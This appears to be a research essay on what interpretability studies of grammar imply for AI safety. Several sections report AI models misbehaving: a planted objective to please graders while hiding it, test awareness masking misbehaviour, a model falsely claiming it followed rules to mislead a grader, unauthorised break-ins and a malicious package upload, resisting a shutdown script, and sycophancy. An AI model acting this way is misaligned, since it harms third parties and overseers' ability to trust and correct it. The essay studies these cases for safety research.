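Suppose that between two checkpoints the parameters move 0.1 along one direction and 0.15 along another, and that an example's loss has a slope of −2 along the first and 1 along the second. If we ignore the correction, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.20 and the second raises it by 0.15. The loss falls by only 0.05 overall, so the total doesn't show the two larger changes. The method then groups examples whose loss changes at the same time along the same direction, since they may depend on the same new skill.

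In a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated them by digit position. POLCA also found the skill of carrying a digit. Kangaslahti and colleagues report interpretable groups in English text too.

This could help with the lack of a theory of goals, because nobody has to define the skill beforehand. A person still has to work out what each group of examples has in common, though, and the method chooses its directions using checkpoints from the whole run, so it too can only be used after training. It also detects a change in the model only if the change affects how the model performs on the training examples. Learning to carry a digit changes many answers, but a model may come to prefer pleasing the grader over the developer without changing any answers while the two agree, as they usually do in training.

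### What an early-warning test would have to show

Some goals might affect behaviour only in rare situations, such as when a model has an opportunity to act without oversight. If a model misbehaves in one situation out of 10,000, a developer who tests 1,000 has about a 90% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. An internal measure would be most valuable for detecting such goals, but only if they can be detected inside the model in the other 9,999 situations. Research on grammar gives little indication of whether they can, because the choice between "is" and "are" comes up constantly.

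A convincing test would set its measure and alarm threshold in advance. Otherwise, researchers could always find something that appeared to change before the goal formed. If a developer tracks 1,000 features at 100 checkpoints, and each feature has a one-in-1,000 chance of crossing the threshold at random at each checkpoint, one run will produce about 100 false alarms.

The test would then need many training runs, only some of which end with the unwanted goal, and the people raising the alarm should not know which ones. The detection method would have to work on runs with new random seeds, where the same function may be in different neurons, and keep working as the model's internal mechanisms change. The alarm would have to come before the best behavioural tests, including ones like those of Højmark and colleagues, detect anything, and early enough to stop or change the training.

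Finally, researchers would have to block the internal change in further training runs and find that the goal no longer forms. In the BERT experiment, however, the penalised model learned some grammar in another way. A model could likewise acquire the same goal in a form that the measure misses, so researchers would need an independent way to check for the goal.

Nobody has run such a test, but a modest version looks feasible. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad data, some of which reliably cause misalignment and some of which do not. Researchers could save checkpoints throughout those runs and track the toxic persona feature to see whether it increases before the first malicious answers or along with them.

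## What interpretability has found about goals and misbehaviour in frontier models

Most safety research on the insides of frontier models examines trained models, so researchers ask the same questions as in research on grammar: which parts matter, what changing them does, and what procedure the model follows. But safety researchers rarely know the right answer in advance, and one way around this is to deliberately build a known answer into the model.

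### An objective planted on purpose

In 2025 Samuel Marks, who also worked on the feature circuits for agreement, and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this model based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Its objective was to please the automated graders used in reinforcement learning, even where their preferences were flawed. Its training began with invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all such graders supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

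In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. But the team also notes that the auditors had a dataset containing some of the incriminating documents, so some of their solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

In a follow-up by Bricken and colleagues, as summarised by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI agents could complete the audit with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text without the fake documents. A developer looking for a goal that nobody planted would not know which documents to include.

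### Putting activations into words

Natural language autoencoders are an attempt to read activations without knowing what to look for. Anthropic's researchers make two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those passages and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards both for a close match:

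```
share explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt vector)
                      / (error of always guessing the average vector)
```

If the rebuilt vectors have an average error of 0.3 and guessing the average has an error of 1, the share explained is 0.7. The copies produce nonsense without preparation, so the researchers first train them on summaries of text written by another Claude model. This brings the share to 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to 0.6 to 0.8.

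This training does not require the passages to be true, or even readable, and many of their specific claims are false. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer correctly identified the subject but named a source the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring words are more often true. But they could only check claims about the text, not claims about what the model was computing.

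The verbalizer also has the problem that Hewitt and Liang identified in probes: it is a complete language model, so it might infer things that the vector does not contain. One check is to edit the passages and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally completes the rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the passage to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

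Researchers can also check the passages against a different method. In one test, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The passages suggested that it had computed the answer before it used the tool. They referred to deception only at the point where the model misreported the tool's result, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The researchers then estimated the causal effects of sparse autoencoder features. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the question, and it had a stronger effect than the feature for "ends in 92" from the tool.

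Activation oracles are a related method in which a model answers a researcher's questions about an activation, such as whether the text is in French. They are more convenient when the researcher has a specific question, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by up to 10%. One oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a model's response to a query about bypassing electronic locks.

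### Repeating the audit without the documents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the planted objective, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. An audit succeeded if the report established that the model knew its habits exploited documented flaws in graders. They trained both kinds of autoencoder on ordinary text, without the fake documents.

| Training data the auditor could search | Adding a natural language autoencoder | Adding a sparse autoencoder |
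|---|---|---|
| None | Some audits succeeded, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved | No reliable gain |
| Only the first stage, including the fake documents | No gain, because searching already worked well | No reliable gain |
| Everything | More audits succeeded | No reliable gain |

In a typical audit that succeeded without training data, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read the activations across its answer. Some passages described the chocolate as a known bias of graders. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the chocolate to the model's other habits.

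This is better evidence than the original audit, but the researchers still benefited from knowing the answer. They read activations from a layer where earlier work had found a feature for graders' biases. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never the graders. The researchers also changed the scoring rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which is reasonable but favours the new method. And the model had been given a description of its own objective, which might not exist for a goal that emerges from reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that some information in activations may be impossible to put into words.

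### Models that recognise a test

Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves the same way outside them. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

The internal evidence came from exploration, not from a planned test of a hypothesis. Anthropic's researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, so they subtracted a direction from its activations. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes how they found it:

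The test direction is the model's activations on a prompt such as "you're in a test" minus its activations on a prompt such as "you are talking to a real user".

new activations = activations − strength × test direction
```

The model misbehaved about 8% of the time when the direction was partly suppressed. No one could have discovered this by reading the original answers, which were all good. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this direction, which came from a single pair of prompts.

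Another possible explanation for the 8% is that the direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it caused bad behaviour that the model would never show in real use. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt that it happened here. They also report that steering with several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail in a test where it could have. A model that no longer mentions a test may still recognise it, so a drop in such remarks is a poor way to check whether steering worked.

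Natural language autoencoders allow a more direct measurement of test awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 words from each of Opus 4.6's answers on 16 evaluations. They counted an answer as test-aware if the autoencoder's passage for any of those words indicated that the model thought it was being tested. More than 5% of answers were test-aware on ten evaluations, and on seven of those ten, none of the answers mentioned being tested. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations.

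There is no record of what the model actually believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall, or at least did not rise, when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. The percentages mean little, because a rule that needs only one hit in 50 would flag about 5% of answers even if each passage had only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it detected less than the model openly expressed, because 50 words are a small sample of a long answer.

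The same method found apparent reasoning about a grader in Claude Mythos Preview. The model's instructions prohibited macros, but it used one and added a line to its program claiming that it had not. The passages described this line as a way to mislead the grader, although the model's written reasoning never mentioned a grader. Anyone reading the program could have seen that the line was false, so the passages added only a possible motive, and this evidence comes from a single transcript.

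### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

The hardest cases are those where a model has already done something harmful and nobody planted the cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Stan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public collection of Python software.

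Anthropic found these cases by reading transcripts. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three, and staff found the fourth in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This larger search found no other cases as serious. Natural language autoencoders could not have done it, because they write about 500 tokens for each activation and become impractical on transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

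Investigators who have a transcript still need to work out why the model acted as it did. Attacking a company's server is a more serious problem if the model recognised that the server was real than if it mistook the server for part of a simulation. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its surroundings drove the decision, and that interpretability is a natural way to find out.

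Anthropic's assessment concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but had not tried to conceal what they did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published nine days earlier, had blamed a security failure and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. These descriptions of conduct help a developer decide what to fix, but they don't identify a part of the model or predict the effect of changing it.

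In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree on why newer models behaved better. They may have had better training, or they may have recognised the test.

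An experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 could help settle this. If suppressing test awareness in a newer model brings back the unauthorised actions, and subtracting random directions of the same size does not, then the model's recognition of the test probably explains much of the improvement. Researchers would also need to check that subtracting the test-awareness direction doesn't itself make the model more reckless, for example by trying it on tasks where the model has no reason to suspect a test.

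### The same four levels

Here is how the safety cases with internal evidence compare on the scale used for grammar:

| Case | Locating the parts | Predicting interventions | Stating the procedure | Accounting for all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted objective | Only a layer and some words | Not part of the audit | No; the audit names the objective, not how it works | No |
| Test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | A direction in the activations | Partly | No | No |
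| Rigged tool in Opus 4.6 | A few features | Estimated | In outline | No |

The agreement circuit in pythia-1b does better on the first two levels than any of these. The rigged tool comes closest, probably because its task has a known right answer and a clear alternative (491 or 492), as agreement does ("is" or "are").

The most useful of these results, that Anthropic could not trust a score of 0%, required the least understanding. Anthropic learned this even though nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test or how this changes its decisions. None of these results reaches the fourth level. A natural language autoencoder that explains 70% of the variation in a model's activations leaves 30% unexplained, and its passages contain false claims, so they do not accurately describe even the 70%.

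### Where sparse autoencoders fell short

DeepMind's researchers spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first they measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could rebuild a model's activations. Nanda and colleagues write that they learned little from this measure, because a perfect score would have been informative but was unrealistic, and nobody knew how much a somewhat lower error mattered.

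Nanda and colleagues learned more from trying to use the features. One prediction was that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better than an ordinary probe on data unlike its training data. This mostly turned out to be false. The features also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. These results led DeepMind to move effort away from the method in March 2025. Nanda and colleagues mention one partial exception, a study in which features made better detectors of personal information, though not on English-only data.

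Nanda's explanation is that the method suits cases where researchers don't know what is going on in a model, because features can suggest ideas they would not have thought of. When they already know which concept they want to detect or change, a probe or a direction from a pair of prompts works better. Grammar is mostly the second kind of case, because linguists supplied the concepts. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that agreement circuits made of ordinary neurons could be about as small as those made of features.

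Sometimes misbehaviour can be explained without internal methods. DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

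### DeepMind's turn to practical problems

On 1 December 2025 Nanda and colleagues announced that DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal, because they were disappointed by their own progress and other people's. They listed obstacles that also came up in the work on grammar, including self-repair and the errors of sparse autoencoders. They added that frontier models now write long chains of reasoning and use tools, which makes their behaviour far harder to trace than the choice of one word. Newer models had also started to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as deception and test awareness.

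The team now starts with a safety problem and chooses a measurable task on a current model to stand in for it. For example, researchers can prepare for future models that recognise tests by trying to suppress test awareness in a model that has it today. The team tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only when those fail. A stand-in task can mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly admit to lying.

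Their general picture of a neural network is close to what the agreement circuit suggests. They think models have some readable structure, which contains the main factors behind a behaviour, and a long tail of messier rules that also affect performance. They attribute interpretability's successes to the readable structure, report little progress on the rest, and are willing to ignore the tail or just limit its influence.

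This plan includes basic research, with limits. Researchers may follow their curiosity, but the team aims to check after two weeks whether the work has produced a testable prediction. Team members disagree about how much undirected research there should be, but accept that some of the field should pursue it. The team holds projects on very small models like GPT-2 Small to a higher standard, because the quirks of such models may not carry over to frontier models. Most research on grammatical circuits would have to meet that standard.

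### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had a similar long-term aim, to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now focuses on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

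One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens inside the model, monitors have to examine the model's internals. Another reason is the growing number of incidents that need explaining, including attacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will change a model's character, since training meant to shape Claude often changes its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

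The team still plans basic research on how models think and generalise from training, but at several levels of abstraction instead of only through small components. It also continues to develop methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved lens, a tool that reads out which concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers, in *Circuits Updates*. The new version more reliably finds intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as a value it has worked out but not written down.

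### Objections to the practical turn

Some critics think practical targets will crowd out understanding. One reader of DeepMind's post replied that it is nearly impossible to say beforehand how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. Nanda and colleagues had partly conceded this in the post, and argued that researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work, so an additional researcher can probably contribute more by doing something practical.

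A blog post called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to the incentives created by the practical approach to interpretability. Interpretability takes a lot of resources, and the practical approach compares it with less demanding methods that never look inside the model, so work continues if it wins that comparison, whether or not it explains anything. The post considers natural language autoencoders a failure on both usefulness and understanding, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a passage, and the verbalizer's output may include thoughts that a monitor is looking for but the model never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses. Their audit is a reasonable answer to the objection about usefulness, since the method beat the alternatives when the auditor had no training data, but not to the objection about understanding.

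Others still consider the ambitious goal realistic. In 2026 Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, argued in a 26,000-word blog post that neural networks may be more legible than most people think. Researchers responded with praise and scepticism. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the company was discussing a partnership with Goodfire or an acquisition of it.

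## What success and failure with grammar imply for AI safety

Methods that can't explain how a model chooses between "is" and "are" seem unlikely to explain its goals. Spelled out, this argument has four premises:

1. Researchers have not fully explained how any language model handles grammar.
2. They are unlikely ever to do so.
3. A model's goals are at least as hard to explain as its grammar.
4. AI safety needs a full explanation of a model's goals.

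If all four premises are true, interpretability can't provide what AI safety needs. The research on grammar clearly supports the first. Even the agreement circuit in pythia-1b, the best case so far, accounts for only 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb, and it operates only after the model has identified the subject. The other three are open to dispute.

### Models too large to explain briefly

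In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a full explanation of a model may be impossible because it would have to be both detailed and short. An advanced model's parameters take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved that problem ages ago.

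A short explanation has to leave something out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. Those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. The agreement circuit, in a model 70 times smaller, has the same problem with adverbs.

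Grammar is a counterexample to part of this argument. The one-sentence rule "a verb takes the number of its subject" correctly predicts both of pythia-1b's choices in 94.8% of test pairs. The rule doesn't make the model unnecessary, because it doesn't explain how to find the subject, which readers can do because they know English. An explanation can therefore be very short if its readers already have the concepts it uses. But this rule describes the model's behaviour, and Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept it and still doubt that anyone will find an equally short description of the mechanism.

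In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to such doubts by arguing that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people. On this view, they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. But the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied is also closed, deterministic and human-made, and the standard techniques of neuroscience did not explain it, so full access to a system is not enough without the right methods.

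Better methods may still come. Futrell and Mahowald warn against what they call the As Good As It Gets Assumption, which treats the present limits of research as permanent. In 1988 Pinker and Prince criticised an early neural network that learned English past tenses, largely because it used odd sound units called Wickelphones. They were right about the units, but later networks didn't use them. In a similar but more modest case from interpretability, Arora and colleagues made agreement circuits about 100 times smaller by changing which numbers they counted as neurons.

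Even so, Futrell and Mahowald don't expect anyone to find a tidy algorithm, so even optimists think a full explanation is unlikely. Hendrycks and Hiscott, too, support some work on a model's insides. They recommend representation engineering, a top-down approach that looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and changes them directly. Anthropic did something similar when it subtracted a direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. The two sides agree more about what is achievable than about whether an incomplete explanation in terms of neurons and circuits is worth the effort.

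### Grammar as a real pattern

Futrell and Mahowald argue that grammatical structure is real even if the mechanism behind it is irreducibly messy. They borrow the idea of a real pattern from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who imagined aliens that can predict human behaviour perfectly using only atomic physics. The aliens can work out that a clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop. But they don't know that the person wants coffee and believes the shop sells it, so they have to start again for the next customer. For Dennett, beliefs and desires are real because they make such predictions simple. They also let us infer what would have happened in other circumstances, such as if the person had believed the shop was closed.

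On this view, a pattern is real because it compresses what it describes. Futrell and Mahowald take an example from Stephen Wolfram. The decimal expansion of 3227/555 is 5.8144144144…, and anyone who notices that 144 repeats forever can work out that the millionth decimal is 4 without calculating the ones before it. The concept of a subject similarly summarizes a great many choices of verb form. A description of agreement that only listed neurons would need a new list for each model and would miss what the lists have in common.

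This is a good answer to anyone who thinks messy mechanisms discredit grammatical concepts. It also suggests that goals could be real patterns. The description "this model tries to please its grader" might predict a lot of behaviour even if no neuron or direction represents that goal. Højmark and colleagues' behavioural measure of reward-seeking fits this view.

However, Futrell and Mahowald accept that real patterns can have exceptions, and safety researchers often care most about the exceptions. Compression can also favour the wrong description. Suppose a model is helpful only when it detects signs that someone is checking. "It is helpful" and "it is helpful when it detects signs of checking" both fit everything testers have seen, and the first is shorter. Only a new kind of situation or evidence from inside the model can show that the second is correct.

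The philosophers Nefdt and Ladyman ask in a commentary whether the patterns are in what speakers produce or in their minds. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a pattern doesn't have to match any single mechanism. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there is probably nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to a belief. This answer creates little difficulty for linguists, but it is a problem for safety researchers, because if a model's goals are like beliefs in this way, a goal could be real and still leave no consistent trace in the activations for a detector to find.

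### The charge of circularity

In another commentary, the linguists Heinz and Rawski object to the thought experiment about a neuron for c-command. They say it reworks standard neuroscience techniques and repeats their circularity and their mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing. They state this objection in one sentence and cite the neuroscientist György Buzsáki for the argument. In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, Buzsáki (2020) complains that neuroscientists inherited many terms from everyday psychology and use the same terms to name what they want to explain and to explain it, as in "we have memory because we remember".

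Applied to grammar, the objection would be that a linguist can define c-command, label thousands of word pairs with it and find matching activity in a model without showing that the model represents c-command. Any property that mostly coincides with c-command in the labelled sentences would match the labels too, including properties that nobody has named.

The choice of which concepts to look for in a model can greatly affect the results. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) mentions research on models that predict moves in the board game Othello. Looking for "black" and "white" in such a model gives very different results from looking for "mine" and "yours".

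The best reply to the charge of circularity is that a circular method could never fail, and searches for grammatical concepts often have. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT's last layer contains information about phrase boundaries that the model doesn't need. Kumon and Yanaka looked for one mechanism behind all the contexts that allow "ever" and found different ones. When Yao and colleagues swapped the number signal in pythia-1b, the verb also changed after nouns they had not used to find the circuit, which their choice of concept did not guarantee. The charge is therefore serious for a study that stops once a probe succeeds, but much weaker for one that also predicts how interventions will affect new sentences.

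Interventions don't help with concepts that nobody thought to look for. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduce this problem because nobody has to choose a concept in advance, but they can only describe activations in existing words. If a model had a concept that no human language has a word for, the autoencoders might describe the nearest familiar one instead.

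Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a model's strategy as not genuinely competent because people do the task differently, which Millière and Rathkopf (2026) call "mechanistic chauvinism". A researcher would make this mistake by concluding that a model has no grammar after searching only for textbook grammar and finding none.

One solution is to let the findings change the concepts. According to Brain Inspired, a podcast that hosted Buzsáki and a critic, David Poeppel, Buzsáki wants to redescribe psychological concepts using discoveries about brain mechanisms. Poeppel thinks psychologists already refine these concepts constantly, and that the concepts are just as valid an object of study. Research on grammar has room for both approaches. Papadimitriou and colleagues started with the linguists' category of subject and found evidence that it is a matter of degree in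 BERT.

### Whether grammar is the easy case

Grammar is easy to study because linguists supply the concepts, a template produces hundreds of minimal pairs, and researchers can work on small models that anyone can download. But the mechanism a model uses for grammar could still be unusually complicated.

Training rewards a model for good grammar in almost every sentence, so it tends to keep even parts that help only slightly. This may explain the long tail of parts that each contribute a little. Models also learn grammar early. Pythia-1b had learned agreement after less than 2% of its training, which left plenty of time for other abilities to build on the same parts. Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits for grammar, facts and reasoning all used every neuron layer.

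The linguist Philip Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, doubts that systems that solve the same problem tend to arrive at similar mechanisms. Sharks, for example, hunt by sensing electric fields, while dolphins use echoes. If models and people differ this much, linguistic theory is a less helpful guide to what is inside a model, and grammar loses some of its main advantage. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from sharks whose brains they could easily examine. That is a good reason for linguists to study models, but it doesn't make the models' mechanisms easier to find.

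They also disagree about how separate the parts of language are. Resnik thinks language consists of very distinct subproblems, whereas Futrell and Mahowald think people process sound, grammar and meaning in a much more unified way. Either view could make grammar hard to explain. If Resnik is right, an explanation of one part of language may reveal little about the others. If language models resemble people as Futrell and Mahowald describe them, a full explanation of grammar must also explain how it interacts with meaning.

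A goal might be simpler than grammar. "Please the grader" applies to every task, so a model could represent it once and use it everywhere. Some safety-relevant signals seem to be compact. A direction derived from a single pair of prompts changed how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved in tests. Ahmad and colleagues found that one or two neurons accounted for more than half of a model's judgment of whether a statement was true.

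But goals look easier than grammar only when we compare detecting a goal with explaining grammar in full. The subject's number is a compact signal too, and a single direction in one attention head has most of the control over the verb. Nobody can explain how pythia-1b finds the right noun, or how Claude recognises a test.

There may also be no goal to find. A 2026 entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* is about whether AI systems that fail will pursue goals nobody intended or be a "hot mess", taking nonsensical actions that don't serve any goal. A goal detector would be useless against the second kind of failure. Explaining such a failure would be more like tracing pythia-1b's agreement errors, which nobody has done.

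A model's goals are plausibly at least as hard to explain fully as its grammar, because researchers have no established theory of goals to work from. There is much less reason to believe that goals are harder to detect.

### How complete an explanation has to be

Whether safety needs a full explanation depends on what it is for:

| Task | What it requires | Effect of the long tail |
|---|---|---|
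| Detecting a known problem | A signal that reliably accompanies the problem | Usually small |
| Finding an unknown problem | A clue that people can follow up | Hides rare or faint problems |
| Ruling a problem out | Knowing that no unexplained part can cause it | Makes it impossible for now |

A detector can miss much of a mechanism and still work. Suppose the signals for deception inside a model add up to 8 units more in deceptive answers than in honest ones, and that readings typically vary by 1 unit for unrelated reasons. A detector that picks up only half of the signal would still measure a gap of 4 units, and with a threshold in the middle it would classify about 98% of answers correctly. The missed part becomes more of a problem if developers penalise the model during training for setting off the detector. The model might then come to deceive through parts that the detector doesn't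 measure, much as BERT learned some grammar without syntactic attention.

Finding an unknown problem doesn't require a complete explanation either, because one good clue is enough to start an investigation. For a long time, though, the clues came from outside interpretability research. Potts, who strongly supports the field, wrote in August 2025 that he could not point to a success story for it in safety. His example of a problem solved without it was GPT-4o's extreme sycophancy, or tendency to flatter and agree with users. People noticed the sycophancy in the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, they worked out the causes without interpretability methods.

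Anthropic's discovery of how test awareness affected Sonnet 4.5 came soon afterwards and is a better candidate. Nanda lists it among the case studies that influenced DeepMind's change of direction. But if a search of this kind finds nothing, that is weak evidence that nothing is there, because the largest and most frequent signals are the easiest to notice.

Ruling out a hidden goal is much harder. Suppose researchers can explain 99.9% of a model's behaviour, and the model has a goal that affects what it does in one situation out of 10,000. The unexplained 0.1% is ten times the share of behaviour that the goal affects, so the explanation could miss the goal entirely. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety, and such confidence would do the most harm when researchers are trying to rule out a hidden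 goal.

The most promising way around this is to establish limits on what the unexplained parts can do without explaining them. Yao and colleagues ran a small test of this kind when they swapped the neurons outside their circuit and found that agreement barely changed. If the unexplained parts could not cause a harmful action even when researchers pushed them towards it, nobody would need to know what each part does. But such a test covers only the inputs that researchers try. The adverb sentences show how easily an ordinary input can fall outside that range, and a hidden goal might be triggered by a much stranger one.

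Behavioural tests have the same limitation. Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, but this doesn't show that they would catch one that sabotages rarely and hides it. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would for now rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

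Safety therefore requires a full explanation only for ruling problems out. The argument from grammar is a good reason not to trust anyone who uses today's methods to certify that a model has no hidden goal. It does little to justify giving up on detecting and investigating problems, which Lindsey and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* now mostly focus on.

### A theory of goals

Linguistics gave interpretability researchers concepts to look for and predictions to test. The main candidate for a similar theory of goals is the everyday psychology of beliefs, desires and intentions, which several philosophers have tried to make precise enough to apply to language models. They list the conditions that an internal state must meet to count as a belief, for example, and then look for a state that meets them. Friedman and Duede review proposals by Herrmann and Levinstein for beliefs, Goldstein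 and Kirk-Giannini for desires, and Williams for intentions:

| State | Some of the conditions | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Usually true, consistent with other beliefs, present across subjects, guides behaviour | Mixed; an early probe for truth failed on negated statements, but later ones did better |
| Desire | Leads the system to act in ways that would fulfil it if its beliefs are true | Few attempts |
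| Intention | Can concern the distant future, resists reconsideration, organises planning | Some internal representations meet some of the conditions |

Friedman and Duede doubt that current methods can distinguish belief from acceptance. A defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across situations, while what someone accepts can change with the practical stakes. A probe trained on true and false statements could pick up either. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to study how a model behaves in many situations, alongside using interpretability.

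Their objection also suggests a use for this kind of theory. To separate belief from acceptance, a researcher could construct a minimal pair by giving a model the same evidence twice and changing only what is at stake. Højmark and colleagues did something comparable for goals by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. Controlling beliefs matters because an action alone rarely reveals a goal. A model that reports a bug in its own code may want to help the user, or it may want a high score and believe that the grader rewards honesty.

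A theory of goals would be harder to check than a theory of grammar. Linguists can ask speakers whether a sentence is acceptable, but researchers have no similar authority to ask what a model's goals are. The closest substitute is to study a model with a planted objective, but that objective may not resemble a goal that forms by itself during training. A good theory of goals would not get rid of the long tail either, since linguistics has not done so for agreement. But with such a theory, researchers would know which pairs of situations to compare and what differences to expect, as they did for agreement before anyone looked inside a language model.
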